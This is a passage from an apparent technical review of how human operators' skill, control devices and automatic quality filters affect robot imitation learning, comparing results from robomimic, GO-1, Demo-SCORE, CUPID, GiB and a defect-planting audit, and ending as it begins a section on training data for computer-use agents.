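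Lazzati and colleagues then deliberately made policies act on old observations. These policies did as well as ones that used action chunking, a common technique in which a policy predicts a run of actions and carries out several before observing again. Part of the benefit of memory may therefore come just from access to slightly older observations. The study did not compare operators of different skill, so it can't explain why memory helped more with the worse operators' recordings on Square.

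Giving a policy information about the arm's current motion is not enough either. When Mandlekar and colleagues added the gripper's speed to the observations, BC-RNN's success rate on the six operators' Square recordings fell from 78.0% to 16.0%. They suspect that the policy relied on details of the recordings that the task didn't require. BC-RNN also differs from plain cloning in its network structure and in training on sequences, and the study did not separate the effects of these differences from the effect of memory.

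### When operators disagree

Mandlekar and colleagues also measured how much averaging over operators' different actions hurts performance, by replacing BC-RNN's five options with a single predicted action. With expert recordings, success fell by only 2 points on both Square and Transport. With the six operators' recordings, it fell from 78.0% to 58.0% on Square and from 65.3% to 27.3% on Transport. The harm from mixing operators therefore depends largely on whether the policy can represent their different actions separately. When the policy used images, the pattern held on Square but not on Transport, where removing the options made almost no difference.

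Operators also work at different speeds. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this with GO-1, a large robot model trained on recordings from the AgiBot World collection. The model predicts a fixed number of future actions at a time. If two people move a slice of bread along the same path but one moves twice as fast, the training data pairs the same starting image with two targets, one ending halfway along the path and the other at its end.

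The researchers' remedy reduces differences in speed but keeps differences in path, which can be useful strategies. They trained a small model to predict the typical speed of movement from the camera images. For each training example, they chose a stretch of the recording, between half and one and a half times the normal length, that covered about the expected amount of movement. They then resampled it to the normal number of steps. The expected speed still varies with the situation, so a robot can slow down to insert a plug or pause while pouring.

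On four real tasks (pouring water, folding shorts, making a sandwich and wiping a table), correcting both the general recordings from the first stage of training and the task-specific ones raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, where 1 means completing every action perfectly. The improvement matched the gain from using 2.5 times as much data in the first stage. Correcting only the general recordings gave 0.49, and correcting only the task-specific ones gave 0.50. When the model had just 15 task-specific demonstrations, the correction raised its sandwich score from 0.35 to 0.52.

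The model was thus still affected by who operated the robot after large-scale training, even though Shi and colleagues describe AgiBot World's operators as skilled and its recordings as rigorously checked. However, they did not grade operators by skill or vary the number of operators, and part of the improvement may come from smoothing out changes of speed within one person's recordings. The correction does not remove pointless pauses or bad habits, and it doesn't suit tasks such as table tennis, where speed is part of the skill.

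### Human errors and machine-made ones

Offline reinforcement learning seems better suited to flawed recordings than cloning is. Both methods learn from fixed recordings, but offline reinforcement learning also uses a reward for success to estimate the value of each action, so in principle it can learn to avoid the mistakes. Mandlekar and colleagues tested two such algorithms, BCQ and CQL. BCQ generates several actions resembling those in the data and takes the one with the highest estimated value. CQL lowers its value estimates for actions that the data don't support.

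The researchers tested these algorithms on human recordings and on imperfect machine-generated ones. To make the machine-generated recordings, they trained an agent by trial and error, saved it at regular intervals and recorded 300 attempts by each saved version. Most versions never succeeded, while the last few succeeded about 70–80% of the time. In another test, on the Can task, one experienced operator made two recordings from each of 100 starting positions, one placing the can correctly and one throwing it out of the robot's reach.

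| Recordings | Plain cloning | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, machine-made | 65.3% | 91.3% | 64.0% |
| Can, machine-made | 64.7% | 75.3% | 1.3% |
| Can, six operators | 86.0% | 62.7% | 22.0% |
| Square, six operators | 52.7% | 14.0% | 0.7% |
| Can, paired success and failure | 64.0% | 44.7% | 6.0% |

BCQ outperformed cloning on both machine-made datasets but did worse on the human ones. CQL failed even on the machine-made Can data, so the evidence for a difference between machine-made and human data comes mainly from BCQ.

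The best success rate on the paired test was 75.3%, although the test should have been easy for an algorithm that uses rewards. The two recordings in each pair are similar until the robot has grasped the can, and then only one earns a reward. BC-RNN reached nearly perfect success with 100 good recordings of Can, so an algorithm that ignored the failures could have done about as well. The best result came from IRIS, which uses value estimates to choose short-term goals and a recurrent network to reach them. BCQ succeeded less than half the time.

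To find the cause, Mandlekar and colleagues gave the part of BCQ that proposes actions the same design and settings as plain cloning. The only remaining difference at use was that BCQ picked among the proposed actions by estimated value, while cloning picked at random. On the expert's Can recordings, cloning succeeded 95.3% of the time and this version of BCQ 32.0%, so picking by estimated value was worse than picking at random.

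It is less clear why the estimates went wrong. The six operators' datasets may offer too little contrast, because when nearly every recording succeeds, the reward distinguishes actions only by how soon success follows. That doesn't explain the paired test, where half the recordings failed. The amount of data could also matter, since the machine-made Can dataset had 3,900 attempts and the six operators' dataset only 300. The results also come from two algorithms available in 2021. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) uses robomimic's six-operator data to test a method that estimates the value of short sequences of actions instead of single ones, but it mainly compares methods that continue training on their own attempts at the task, which can correct bad estimates.

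*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar difference in another family of methods, adversarial imitation, in which one network learns to tell the agent's behavior from the demonstrator's while the agent learns to fool it. The researchers trained more than 500,000 agents with varied settings. For two simulated-hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, they had demonstrations from both people and expert automated agents.

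The best settings depended on the source of the demonstrations. Letting the first network see the demonstrator's actions as well as the resulting situations usually helped when the demonstrations came from automated agents, but hurt when they came from people. The human demonstrations also needed stronger safeguards against memorizing details. Orsini and colleagues point out that people may sit idle while they think, so that in a given situation the recorded action is usually "do nothing" and only rarely the useful one. People could also end a demonstration when they chose, whereas the agent always had to act for 200 steps. That difference comes from the recording setup. Orsini and colleagues also caution against drawing general conclusions from two tasks.

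Many of the theoretical papers simulate people who make independent random errors. Neither study did this, and both suggest that such simulations omit important features of human behavior. A random slip added to each action is unrelated to what happened earlier, so it doesn't reproduce a pause, a repeated attempt or a habit that one operator has and another lacks. Experiments with artificial noise can show that a mechanism such as the cancellation of independent errors exists, but they are a poor basis for choosing an algorithm for human recordings. A developer who chose between BCQ and cloning based on results from the machine-made Lift data would have gained 26 points there and lost 39 on Square with human data. It helps to simulate specific habits instead, as Zeng and colleagues did with delays and retries.

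### The control device

An operator's skill also depends on the controls. In hand-guiding, or kinesthetic teaching, a person moves the robot arm through the task by hand, so they don't have to learn how a joystick maps to the arm. *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) compares hand-guiding with a virtual reality controller, which the arm follows as the hand moves, and a 3D mouse, which sets the arm's speed and direction.

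One person made all the training recordings to keep personal style out of the comparison. The demonstrator was new to all three devices, practiced equally with each, and recorded 100 demonstrations per device for each of three tasks, switching devices after every ten. The researchers used the recordings to train diffusion policies, which generate a sequence of actions by refining random numbers step by step. Policies trained on hand-guided recordings performed best at opening a drawer, by a large margin, and at turning a glass upside down, but did worse at pressing the pump of a sanitizer bottle.

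The failure on the third task was a recording error. Hand-guiding records the arm's positions but not the motor commands needed to reach them, so the robot must replay the motion to produce those commands. The positions contain almost no information about how hard a person presses on a pump, so the replayed arm reached the pump but did not press hard enough. Li and colleagues added a correction based on the previous replay, which let the robot complete the task but made the recorded actions jerky.

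On the two tasks without strong contact, hand-guided actions varied less between similar situations, while recordings from the other devices covered a wider range of situations. Policies trained on a mixture of hand-guided and virtual reality recordings did 20% better on average than policies trained on recordings from one device. On the glass task, though, the mixture succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 70% for hand-guiding alone, a difference of one trial in 20.

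Li and colleagues also had 12 students use all three devices. The students needed less practice with hand-guiding before they felt ready (p = 0.038), but most said they would choose another device for large-scale data collection, since hand-guiding is tiring. *A System for Imitation Learning of Contact-Rich Bimanual Manipulation Policies* (2022), an earlier study with eight people, also found that hand-guiding gave smoother, shorter motions than a 3D mouse. Participants rated the workload of hand-guiding at 30.88, against 59.33 for the mouse. However, hand-guiding made the robot's force readings unusable, because the sensors picked up the person's pushing.

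The comparison between virtual reality and the 3D mouse is less settled. Li and colleagues' user study found no statistically significant difference between the two. *Static Is Not Enough* (2026) found that participants using virtual reality succeeded more often, finished sooner and needed fewer attempts on every task. The mouse controls speed rather than position, which made fast or continuous movements especially hard. That study did not log the arm's trajectories or train policies on them, so it shows that demonstrations were easier to give in virtual reality, but not that an agent would learn more from them.

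Software can also take over part of the control. *NestDex* (2026) compared recordings of people controlling a robot hand with and without a software copilot. Among policies that controlled the finger joints directly, those trained on assisted recordings did better on every task that people could also record unaided. On one task, moving an object with tongs, people never succeeded without help, so only the assisted recordings could train a policy. *Adaptor* (2026), which tests another assistance system, compared operators who had practiced for 30, 60 or 120 minutes. Their success at controlling the robot rose with practice under every method tested, but the comparison did not cover policies trained on their recordings.

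### Novices, experts and diffusion policies

Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, trained modern policies on recordings by novices and experts. Eighteen novices and four experts used hand tracking to make a simulated five-fingered robot hand put a mug in a box. The novices practiced for at least ten minutes and until they had succeeded 20 times. Everyone then made 100 attempts. The six novices who, like the experts, saw the hand in its real shape succeeded in 53% of attempts, compared with 90% for the experts.

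The researchers discarded the failures and trained diffusion policies on 100 successful recordings from each group, so neither failed attempts nor the amount of data could explain a difference. A policy using a depth camera put the mug in the box within 20 seconds about 62% of the time when trained on expert recordings, and about 48% when trained on recordings from novices who saw the same hand. For a policy that received the positions of a few points on the hand and mug, the figures were about 70% and 56%. The gap between experts and an average novice may be larger, because the researchers sampled from the pooled successes and the most successful novices contributed the most recordings.

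The 14-point gap shows that diffusion policies, though more capable than plain cloning, still learned less from novices' successful demonstrations than from experts'. The exact size of the experts' lead is uncertain because their group was small and included the paper's first author. The gap is smaller than the 37 points that separated robomimic's better and worse operators on Square with plain cloning, but the tasks, controls and people were all different, so the comparison doesn't show that diffusion policies tolerate novices better.

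The other 12 novices saw the robot hand as 11 points at the fingertips and joints, so the hand no longer blocked their view of the mug. For six of them, the display highlighted only the thumb and index finger. These six succeeded in 441 of 600 attempts, compared with 320 for the novices who saw the real hand, and were the most consistent novice group on four of five measures of movement.

Yet with the depth-camera policy, this group's recordings gave the lowest success rate of any novice group, at 46.3%. With the policy that received the same points the operators had seen, they gave the highest, at 57.3%. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the operator's display and the policy's inputs together. With six people per group, individual differences could account for some of the reversal. Still, it suggests that recordings should not be judged only by how often the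 operator succeeded or how smoothly the arm moved.

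## Trials of automatic filters, on human data and on planted defects

Robomimic's operators had known levels of experience, but large datasets seldom come with reliable grades for every contributor. Several groups have therefore written programs that score each demonstration for quality and drop the lowest. Some scores measure how smoothly the arm moves, some predict human labels, and some estimate how each demonstration affects the trained policy. Computing the scores can take a few seconds or require a hundred or more test runs on a robot.

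Filtering also shrinks the dataset, so a trial needs two comparisons. If a policy trained on filtered data beats one trained on a random subset of the same size, the filter's score ranks recordings better than chance. Filtering is worthwhile only if the policy also beats one trained on all the recordings.

### Smoothness and frequency scores

Skilled arm movements are usually smooth, while tremor, hesitation and repeated corrections make the speed change abruptly. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, rank recordings on this basis, without labels or a trained policy. Their method, RINSE, offers two scores. Spectral arc length, or SAL, starts from the speed of the gripper at each moment. A Fourier transform splits this signal into slow and fast oscillations, and the score is the length of the curve that plots their strength against frequency, with a minus sign:

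SAL = −Σ √((f_k − f_(k−1))² + (L_k − L_(k−1))²)

Here f_k is the k-th frequency and L_k is the logarithm of the strength at that frequency. Jitter makes the curve longer, so a score closer to zero means smoother motion.

The other score, trajectory-envelope distance (TED), splits a recording wherever the gripper makes or breaks contact, fits a simple curve to the path in each piece, and measures how far the real path strays from that curve. Splitting at contacts reduces the penalty for the abrupt changes that grasping requires.

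Kulkarni and colleagues trained diffusion policies on robomimic's human recordings, keeping only the smoothest:

| Recordings | Kept | Success with all data | Filtered by SAL | Filtered by TED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, six operators | 50 of 300 | 39% | 55% | 46% |
| Transport, better operators | 25 of 50 | 42% | 54% | 36% |
| Square, six operators | 50 of 300 | 76% | 72% | 75% |
| Square, better operators | 50 of 100 | 78% | 82% | 82% |
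| Tool Hang, skilled operators | 100 of 200 | 63% | 71% | 58% |

The largest gain was 16 percentage points, on the two-armed Transport task. On Square, discarding five-sixths of the recordings slightly lowered success. TED made policies clearly worse in two of the five tests. A developer would have to train a policy with each score to find out which one suits a task.

Part of the Transport gain may come from faster training. On Square, a policy trained on 50 recordings reached 75% after about 40,000 training steps, while the policy trained on all 300 needed about 450,000. Kulkarni and colleagues report only that training lasted at least 100,000 steps, so the Transport policy trained on all the data may not have finished learning.

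They also tested policies on a real robot arm that pushed a block, with 25 trials per policy. Training on the best 100 of 200 recordings, as ranked by TED, gave 88% success, compared with 68% for all 200 and an average of 59% for random sets of 100. On a pick-and-place task, keeping 40 of 80 recordings gave 76%, the same as using them all.

Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, propose a simpler score based on the gripper's position:

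W = Σ |X_d(Ω)|²

X_d(Ω) is the strength of the oscillation at frequency Ω along axis d, and the sum runs over all frequencies and all three axes. The filter drops the recordings with the highest W. Scoring a dataset takes about 10 seconds, compared with five or six hours for two methods that train models first.

The researchers filtered two datasets, robomimic and Layman2, and kept half of the recordings. Layman2 contains 300 recordings of each of two tasks, Can and Square, by 15 people without robotics expertise. When policies received object positions, filtering raised success on Layman2 from 31% to 86% on Can and from 44% to 79% on Square. On robomimic's Square data, success rose only from 87% to 90%. When policies received camera images, the gains on Layman2 were smaller, from 5% to 21% on Can and from 21% to 34% on Square. The researchers did not train policies on a random half of the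 data for comparison.

Five older adults in a retirement facility each recorded 15 to 20 demonstrations of opening a microwave with a robot arm. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5, a large pretrained robot model, on each person's recordings. Keeping only 60% of the recordings raised average success from 15% to 38%, with 20 runs per person. All five policies improved, but two succeeded in only one more run than before.

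However, the formula for W does not measure smoothness. By Parseval's theorem, the total power over all frequencies equals the sum of the squared positions over time, multiplied by the number of time steps, so it does not depend on whether the power lies in slow or fast oscillations. An operator who follows the same path at half speed takes twice as many steps and gets four times the score, even though the slower motion is no rougher.

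Unless the software does something the formula omits, W therefore ranks recordings largely by duration. Duration is a plausible sign of skill in these datasets, because robomimic's worse operators took almost twice as long on Square as the better ones. The success rates still show that the filter helped, but they are weak evidence that frequency was the reason. Sojib and colleagues compared W with path length and jerk, a measure of sudden changes in acceleration, but not with duration.

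### Scores learned from labels and from test runs

A program can instead learn what people consider a good demonstration. Kuhar and colleagues used 150 of robomimic's Square recordings, each labeled good, okay or bad according to its operator's group. Their program cuts the recordings into segments of 48 steps and trains a network to score pairs of segments, giving the higher score to the one from the better-labeled recording. The network also receives each segment's position in the recording, because the same motion can be appropriate at one stage and a mistake at another. The quality score for an unlabeled recording is the share of its segments that the program judges good.

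When the same six operators had made the labeled and unlabeled recordings, 43 of the program's top 50 choices came from the "good" group. BC-RNN, robomimic's cloning method with memory, succeeded 66% of the time when trained on these 50 plus the 50 best labeled recordings. That matched the result with perfect selection, compared with 44% when the added recordings were random. With new operators, 39 of the top 50 choices were good. Policies trained on those 50 alone succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 46% for perfect selection and 20% for random selection. That test had only one new operator at each quality level, so it is weak evidence of how well the score would work with more operators.

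These trials show that the score ranks recordings well, but they did not include a policy trained on all the data. Mandlekar and colleagues had reported 78.0% success for BC-RNN trained on all 300 Square recordings. The test procedures may have differed, but the comparison suggests that a developer who already had the 300 recordings would have got a worse policy by keeping only the 100 that gave 66%. On a real robot, the filter raised success at stacking cubes to 80%, from 50% with random selection, a difference of three trials in ten.

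Human labels can also miss what makes a demonstration hard for a robot to copy. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, use the policy's own results instead. Their method, Demo-SCORE, has four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run saved versions of it from several points in training, and record which runs succeed.
3. Train a small classifier to predict from the robot's position whether a run will succeed, and check it on runs from a different version of the policy.
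4. Average the predicted chance of success over each demonstration, drop those below a threshold, and train again.

The threshold is the average prediction over the runs used to train the classifier, so the developer doesn't have to choose how many demonstrations to keep. In simulated tests on a peg task like Square, the datasets mixed demonstrations by one skilled person with demonstrations by scripted controllers. The method removed 16% to 67% of the demonstrations, and average success rose from 79.9% to 94.4%. Without the check on a different version of the policy, average success reached only 88.5%, because the classifier learned peculiarities of its training runs.

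On four real tasks with two robot arms, such as putting a spoon in a holder, filtering raised the success rate by 15 to 40 percentage points over 30 trials per policy. The datasets held 40 to 120 successful recordings in which Chen and colleagues had deliberately varied how they grasped objects. For a longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans, they used 124 crowdsourced and 100 expert recordings from an earlier project. The policy trained on all of these recordings never completed the task, so they had to train the classifier on how many of five subtasks each run completed. The policy trained on the filtered data completed the task 20% of the time.

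The real-robot filters used 100 to 125 test runs per task, and someone had to judge whether each run succeeded. In simulation, fewer than 100 runs were enough for 92.0% success on the peg task. Chen and colleagues point out that a developer who already tests several versions of a policy can reuse those runs.

### Influence scores

Demo-SCORE identifies demonstrations that resemble failed runs, but resemblance does not show that training on a demonstration caused the failures. Influence functions address this more directly by estimating, without retraining the model, how it would change if one training example counted slightly more.

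Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, use a simplified version. For each recorded step they compute g(s, a), the direction in which training on that step would push the policy's parameters, scaled to length 1. They compare it with the directions for steps in a small set of trusted demonstrations:

score(s, a) = max g(s′, a′) · g(s, a)

The maximum is over all trusted steps (s′, a′). The product is 1 if both steps would change the parameters in the same direction, 0 if their effects are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. A trusted example of lifting may be little help in judging a grasp, so taking the maximum compares each step with the most relevant trusted one. The program averages the scores over each recording and keeps the recordings with the highest averages.

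Robomimic's paired Can dataset contains 100 successes and 100 deliberate failures. Lee and colleagues used 10 trusted recordings to choose 100 to keep, and 99.4% of the steps they kept came from successes. The resulting policies succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best rival filter. They also filtered 100 recordings of a real robot grasping a banana, 60 successful and 40 failed, and kept 60. The robot then succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the best rival filter.

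In both tests, the researchers gave the filter the exact number of successful recordings. On the Can task, they also cut the reaching motion out of the trusted examples for their own method, because successes and failures share that part. Doing this in practice would require knowing where the two kinds of recording diverge. A person could also have removed the failures without a score, by watching the end of each recording. In a cabinet-opening test, the researchers replaced the trusted human demonstrations with 20 runs of a partly successful policy and still improved on training with all the data.

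*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates each demonstration's effect on the policy's success rate. The method runs the trained policy and calculates how strongly each step of a demonstration encouraged the actions the policy took. It adds up these influences for each run, multiplies the sum by +1 if the run succeeded and −1 if it failed, and averages over all runs. A demonstration therefore scores badly if it mainly encouraged actions in failed runs. The method used 100 runs per task in simulation and 25 on a real robot, and calculating the influences takes about as much computation as training the policy.

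In one test, a real robot tied a rope around a cleat in a figure of eight. The 160 recordings ranged from steady, error-free demonstrations to ones with retries and uneven speed. Choosing among them with CUPID raised success by 38%, averaged over two curation tasks, removing recordings from an existing dataset and selecting new ones to add. The recordings chosen with a diffusion policy also improved π0, a large pretrained robot model, so poor demonstrations in the fine-tuning data still lowered π0's performance despite its large-scale pretraining.

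### When removing data helps

Agia and colleagues found that the amount of data needed varied widely between robomimic tasks. On Lift, the easiest task, about 15% of the six operators' recordings were enough for the best results, so most of the data was redundant but harmless. On Square, removing almost any recording lowered success. On Transport, policies trained on fewer than 100 of the 300 recordings did better than a standard diffusion policy trained on all of them. Agia and colleagues chose those recordings by combining CUPID's score with a separate score that penalizes recordings with unusually inconsistent influences.

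Kulkarni and colleagues, using quite different scores, also found a large gain on Transport and none on the six operators' Square data. The need for a filter therefore seems to depend on the task as well as on who made the recordings. Agia and colleagues suggest that filtering helps most on complex tasks that need precision. Square also needs precision, but policies trained on it seem to gain more from the variety in the recordings than they lose from poor technique.

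Knowing the operators' skill exactly did not reliably improve results either. When Agia and colleagues removed recordings in order of the operators' grades, starting with the worst, the average grade rose but success fell on two of the three tasks. On Layman2's Can task, the spectral filter beat selection by grades, 86% to 71%. Checking whether a filter agrees with human grades is therefore a poor substitute for training a policy on the filtered data and testing it.

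CUPID did badly when another group tested it. In Sojib and colleagues' tests with W, policies trained on the half of the data that CUPID selected averaged 53% success, compared with 58% for policies trained on unfiltered data. On robomimic's Square data, success fell from 87% to 77%, which fits Agia and colleagues' own finding that almost any removal does harm there. On Layman2, the unfiltered policies failed most of the time, so CUPID had few successful runs to learn from. The two studies may also have implemented CUPID differently.

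Most of these methods rank recordings but don't determine how many to keep. In the block-pushing test, keeping 150, 100 and 50 recordings with TED gave success rates of 80%, 88% and 84%. Lee and colleagues recommend trying several sizes. Each size requires training and testing another policy, so the search can be slow even when the score takes only ten seconds to compute. Reporting only the best size also overstates the gain, because the highest of several noisy results is partly due to luck.

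### Keeping the good parts

*Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) filters recordings one subtask at a time, because a person may pick up a coffee pod clumsily and then insert it perfectly. Dropping the whole recording would lose a good example of insertion.

GiB first trains a cloning policy while learning which whole recordings to ignore. It tends to ignore recordings with unusual actions, paths or end states, on the assumption that good recordings outnumber bad ones. It then splits every recording into subtasks, such as picking up and inserting, and uses the recordings it did not ignore to model the normal range of situations in each subtask. It measures each recorded subtask's average distance from that range and removes the most distant ones. The method needs no quality labels or test runs, but someone must write rules for splitting the task and choose how many subtasks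 to remove.

The researchers combined recordings by one expert with recordings by five people aged 31 to 61 who had no technical background. They trained diffusion policies on four simulated tasks:

| Task | Expert and non-expert recordings | All data | Expert recordings only | GiB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 40 and 30 | 34% | 45% | 49% |
| Putting away a mug | 40 and 20 | 73% | 79% | 79% |
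| Making coffee | 40 and 30 | 73% | 81% | 76% |
| Kitchen, seven subtasks | 30 and 20 | 79% | 77% | 87% |

GiB averaged 73%, compared with 71% for its first stage alone, which drops whole recordings. This difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the simulations provide little evidence that saving the good parts of recordings is worth the extra work.

The difference was much larger on a real robot, which had to put a piece of broccoli in a drawer and close it. Policies trained on all 60 recordings completed the task 15% of the time, compared with 45% after a filter removed whole recordings and 70% with GiB. Training on only the 40 good recordings also gave 15%, and it is unclear why an imperfect filter that drops whole recordings did three times as well as perfect removal of the bad ones. Two of the researchers had staged the 20 bad recordings to imitate common mistakes,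 and these may have been easier to separate from good behavior than natural mistakes.

Filtering parts of demonstrations instead of whole ones can distort the dataset. When Lee and colleagues kept individual steps with high influence scores, they got too many grasping moments and too few reaching motions. Selecting whole demonstrations kept the full sequence and gave better policies. Chen and colleagues found little difference on the peg task, where Demo-SCORE reached 93.4% by filtering short runs of actions and 94.4% by filtering whole demonstrations.

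### An audit with planted defects

In human recordings, nobody knows exactly which steps are wrong. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, avoided this problem by planting errors in clean recordings. The recordings came from a scripted controller that picked up an object and carried it to a goal in a simple simulator. Bedi damaged 40% of them and tested whether seven scores could identify the damaged ones.

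One set of defects was subtle: shaky actions, a rapid tremor, recordings cut short and detours in the middle. The other was a structural error, in which the gripper opened too early and dropped the object on the way to the goal. Bedi trained every policy on 150 recordings, so differences in success could not come from the amount of data. Bedi tested each policy 50 times and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

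Five of the scores use only the recorded actions. Four of these measure the smoothness of the actions (a version of spectral arc length), their spread (entropy), the length of the recording, and how unusual its action statistics are (an isolation forest). The fifth is an ensemble that combines such features. The other two scores also use the path of the arm and the object. The nearest-neighbor score compares each recording with the most similar others, and trajectory alignment compares it with the dataset's overall pattern.

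In the table, detection is the chance that a clean recording scores higher than a damaged one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every damaged recording scores higher than every clean one.

| Filter | Detection, subtle defects | Success, subtle defects | Detection, early release | Success, early release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.3% | – | 36.0% |
| Perfect filter | – | 72.0% | – | 62.7% |
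| Isolation forest | 0.97 | 71.3% | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.87 | not reported | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Trajectory alignment | 0.53 | not reported | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| Length | 0.63 | 56.7% | 0.50 | 38.7% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 70.0% | 0.24 | 27.3% |
| Ensemble | 0.00 | 56.0% | 0.29 | 32.0% |
| Entropy | 0.00 | 41.3% | 0.47 | 30.7% |

When the defects were subtle, the best filter recovered nearly all of the lost success. With early release, the nearest-neighbor filter raised success by 12.0 points out of a possible 26.7. Bedi describes this share as a third, but the paper's figures give about 45%. No filter that used only actions produced a clear improvement.

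Even good detection leaves many damaged recordings in the data. If a filter keeps 60% of the recordings, and the scores of damaged and intact recordings follow bell curves of equal width, about 18% of the kept recordings are damaged at a detection score of 0.86 and about 25% at 0.76. The early releases that remain still reinforce each other, because they all teach the same wrong action in similar situations. Bedi suggests that trajectory alignment helped less because comparing a recording with the dataset's overall pattern dilutes the signal more than comparing it with its nearest neighbors.

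The success rates for subtle defects are uncertain. They varied widely between the three seeds, with standard deviations of up to 20 points, and they did not match the filters' detection scores. The ensemble ranked almost every damaged recording above every clean one, so it should have made the training data much worse, yet the success rate was about the same as with no filter. Smoothness detected the defects no better than guessing, but its success rate was within 2 points of that for perfect filtering. Bedi therefore treats the success rates as preliminary and relies more on the detection scores.

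The audit also covers only one task in a simulator without realistic contact, one simple type of policy, and clean recordings made by a script. Bedi chose some defects that would show up in the actions and others that would show up only in the path, which is part of why the action-only scores missed the early release. The audit shows that a filter can fail in this way, but not how often this happens with human recordings.

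### Why smoothness helps in one trial and hurts in another

Smoothness filtering raised success on Transport from 39% to 55%. In Bedi's simulator, with early releases as the planted defect, success fell from 36.0% to 27.3% after filtering. That drop is within the variation between seeds, but the filter's detection score of 0.24 is well below chance, so it tended to rate damaged recordings above undamaged ones.

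The recordings contained different kinds of error. Robomimic's operators all finished the task but differed in how much they hesitated, wobbled and corrected themselves, and smoothness measures this execution noise reasonably well. In Bedi's structural test, the arm could move smoothly while the gripper opened at the wrong time. Kulkarni and colleagues state that RINSE assumes someone has already removed failed attempts. Checking whether the object reached the goal would have removed all of Bedi's early releases before the smoothness filter was applied.

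A developer can therefore check outcomes first and use smoothness to choose among the successes. This misses structural errors that pass the outcome check, such as an expense claim filed competently for the wrong month. It also doesn't reveal missing information. Smoothness ranks hand-guided recordings above those made with other control devices, even though the hand-guided ones lacked the force needed to press the pump in Li and colleagues' tests.

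Smoothness did not detect the subtle defects in Bedi's audit either, although these included tremor. This may be because the set also contained recordings cut to about half their length, which may have looked smoother than complete ones. The evidence for using smoothness to detect execution noise therefore comes from the trials with human data.

### What filters remove besides errors

Filtering for consistency can discard a rare strategy that works. Agia and colleagues recorded 80 demonstrations of sliding a box under a shelf and 40 of lifting it into position first. They then shifted the weight inside the box so that sliding no longer worked. A policy trained on all the recordings always slid the box and always failed. The CUPID filter linked these failures to the sliding demonstrations, and the policy trained on the filtered data succeeded 84–88% of the time. Two scores that favor consistent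 demonstrations rated lifting lower because it varied more, and policies trained on the data selected with those scores kept sliding the box.

CUPID could identify the better strategy only because its test runs used the altered box. With the original box, sliding would have succeeded, and the same method might not have protected the lifting demonstrations. A score based on test runs can favor strategies that work under the tested conditions at the expense of ones needed later.

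Demo-SCORE removes some successful strategies on purpose. In the real-robot tests, it tended to drop demonstrations of approaching a strawberry from above or grasping a pen by the edge of its cap. People could do both reliably, but the policy could not. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this narrows the range of situations in the data. They recommend the method for the final stage of training on a task but advise against it for pretraining, where variety may be more useful.

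Filters can sometimes distinguish variety from error. GiB tested two filters on 60 recordings of picking up a pot, of which 20 used the left handle, 20 used the right and 20 contained mistakes. Both filters identified all the mistakes. However, the two valid strategies were equally common, and a strategy that only a few people use would be harder to recognize as normal.

Removing correct recordings can help when the dataset is unbalanced. In another test by Agia and colleagues, a robot had to pull a book straight out if it stood alone, but lift it out carefully if another book lay on top. None of the recordings contained a mistake, but most of those with a white background showed the book alone, so the policy learned to pull straight out whenever the background was white. CUPID removed half of the recordings, including many examples of pulling straight out against white, and the success rate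 rose from 44% to 84%.

Filters are also likely to discard recoveries. In one of GiB's recordings, the distance from normal behavior jumped as the robot nudged a coffee pod upright, then decreased over the next 200 steps as the task got back on track. A filter that averages distance counts the nudge against the recording, even though the nudge shows how to get out of trouble. GiB proposes using the decreasing distance to identify recoveries, but the method does not yet do this. Demo-SCORE has a similar weakness in principle. If most policy runs that reach an awkward position fail, its classifier will give that position a low score, even in a demonstration where the person escapes from it.

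None of these trials separately measured whether policies trained on filtered data recover less well from their own mistakes. In the rope-tying test, the lower-quality recordings contained retries and recoveries, and removing many of these recordings improved overall success. The harm from their mistakes must have outweighed any benefit from their recoveries. A developer could also label flawed recordings instead of removing them.

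Filters may also discard demonstrations that look poor because the situation was difficult. Kulkarni and colleagues asked operators how hard each recording had been and found that the ones rated easier were smoother, which they present as evidence that smoothness matches people's judgment of quality. But it also means that keeping only the smoothest recordings removes hard cases more often than easy ones, and the policy may most need examples of the hard cases. Path length has the same problem, since even a skilled operator has to move farther to reach a more distant object. Comparing recordings only with others from similar starting positions would reduce this bias, but none of these filters does so.

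## Training ablations: turning screen recordings into lessons for software agents

Filtering removes recordings, or parts of them, from the dataset. Developers of computer-use agents usually also change the recordings themselves. They merge raw events into actions, choose a screenshot for each action, add written reasoning and sometimes rewrite the task. Each change can remove, hide or introduce errors. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from ablations, experiments that train the same model with and without one part of the process.

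Wang and colleagues describe how they turned recordings into training examples for OpenCUA and its dataset, AgentNet. They recruited 634 part-time annotators and spent about $20,000 on recordings of some 22,000 tasks. The annotators chose their own tasks from a list of about 200 applications and websites, because people differ in how well they know professional tools. This probably prevented many errors caused by unfamiliarity, although Wang and colleagues concede that annotators did not always know the most efficient method, such as a keyboard shortcut or a script. Reviewers graded each task on the clarity, variety and complexity of its goal, not on whether every step was correct.

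### From thousands of events to a few actions

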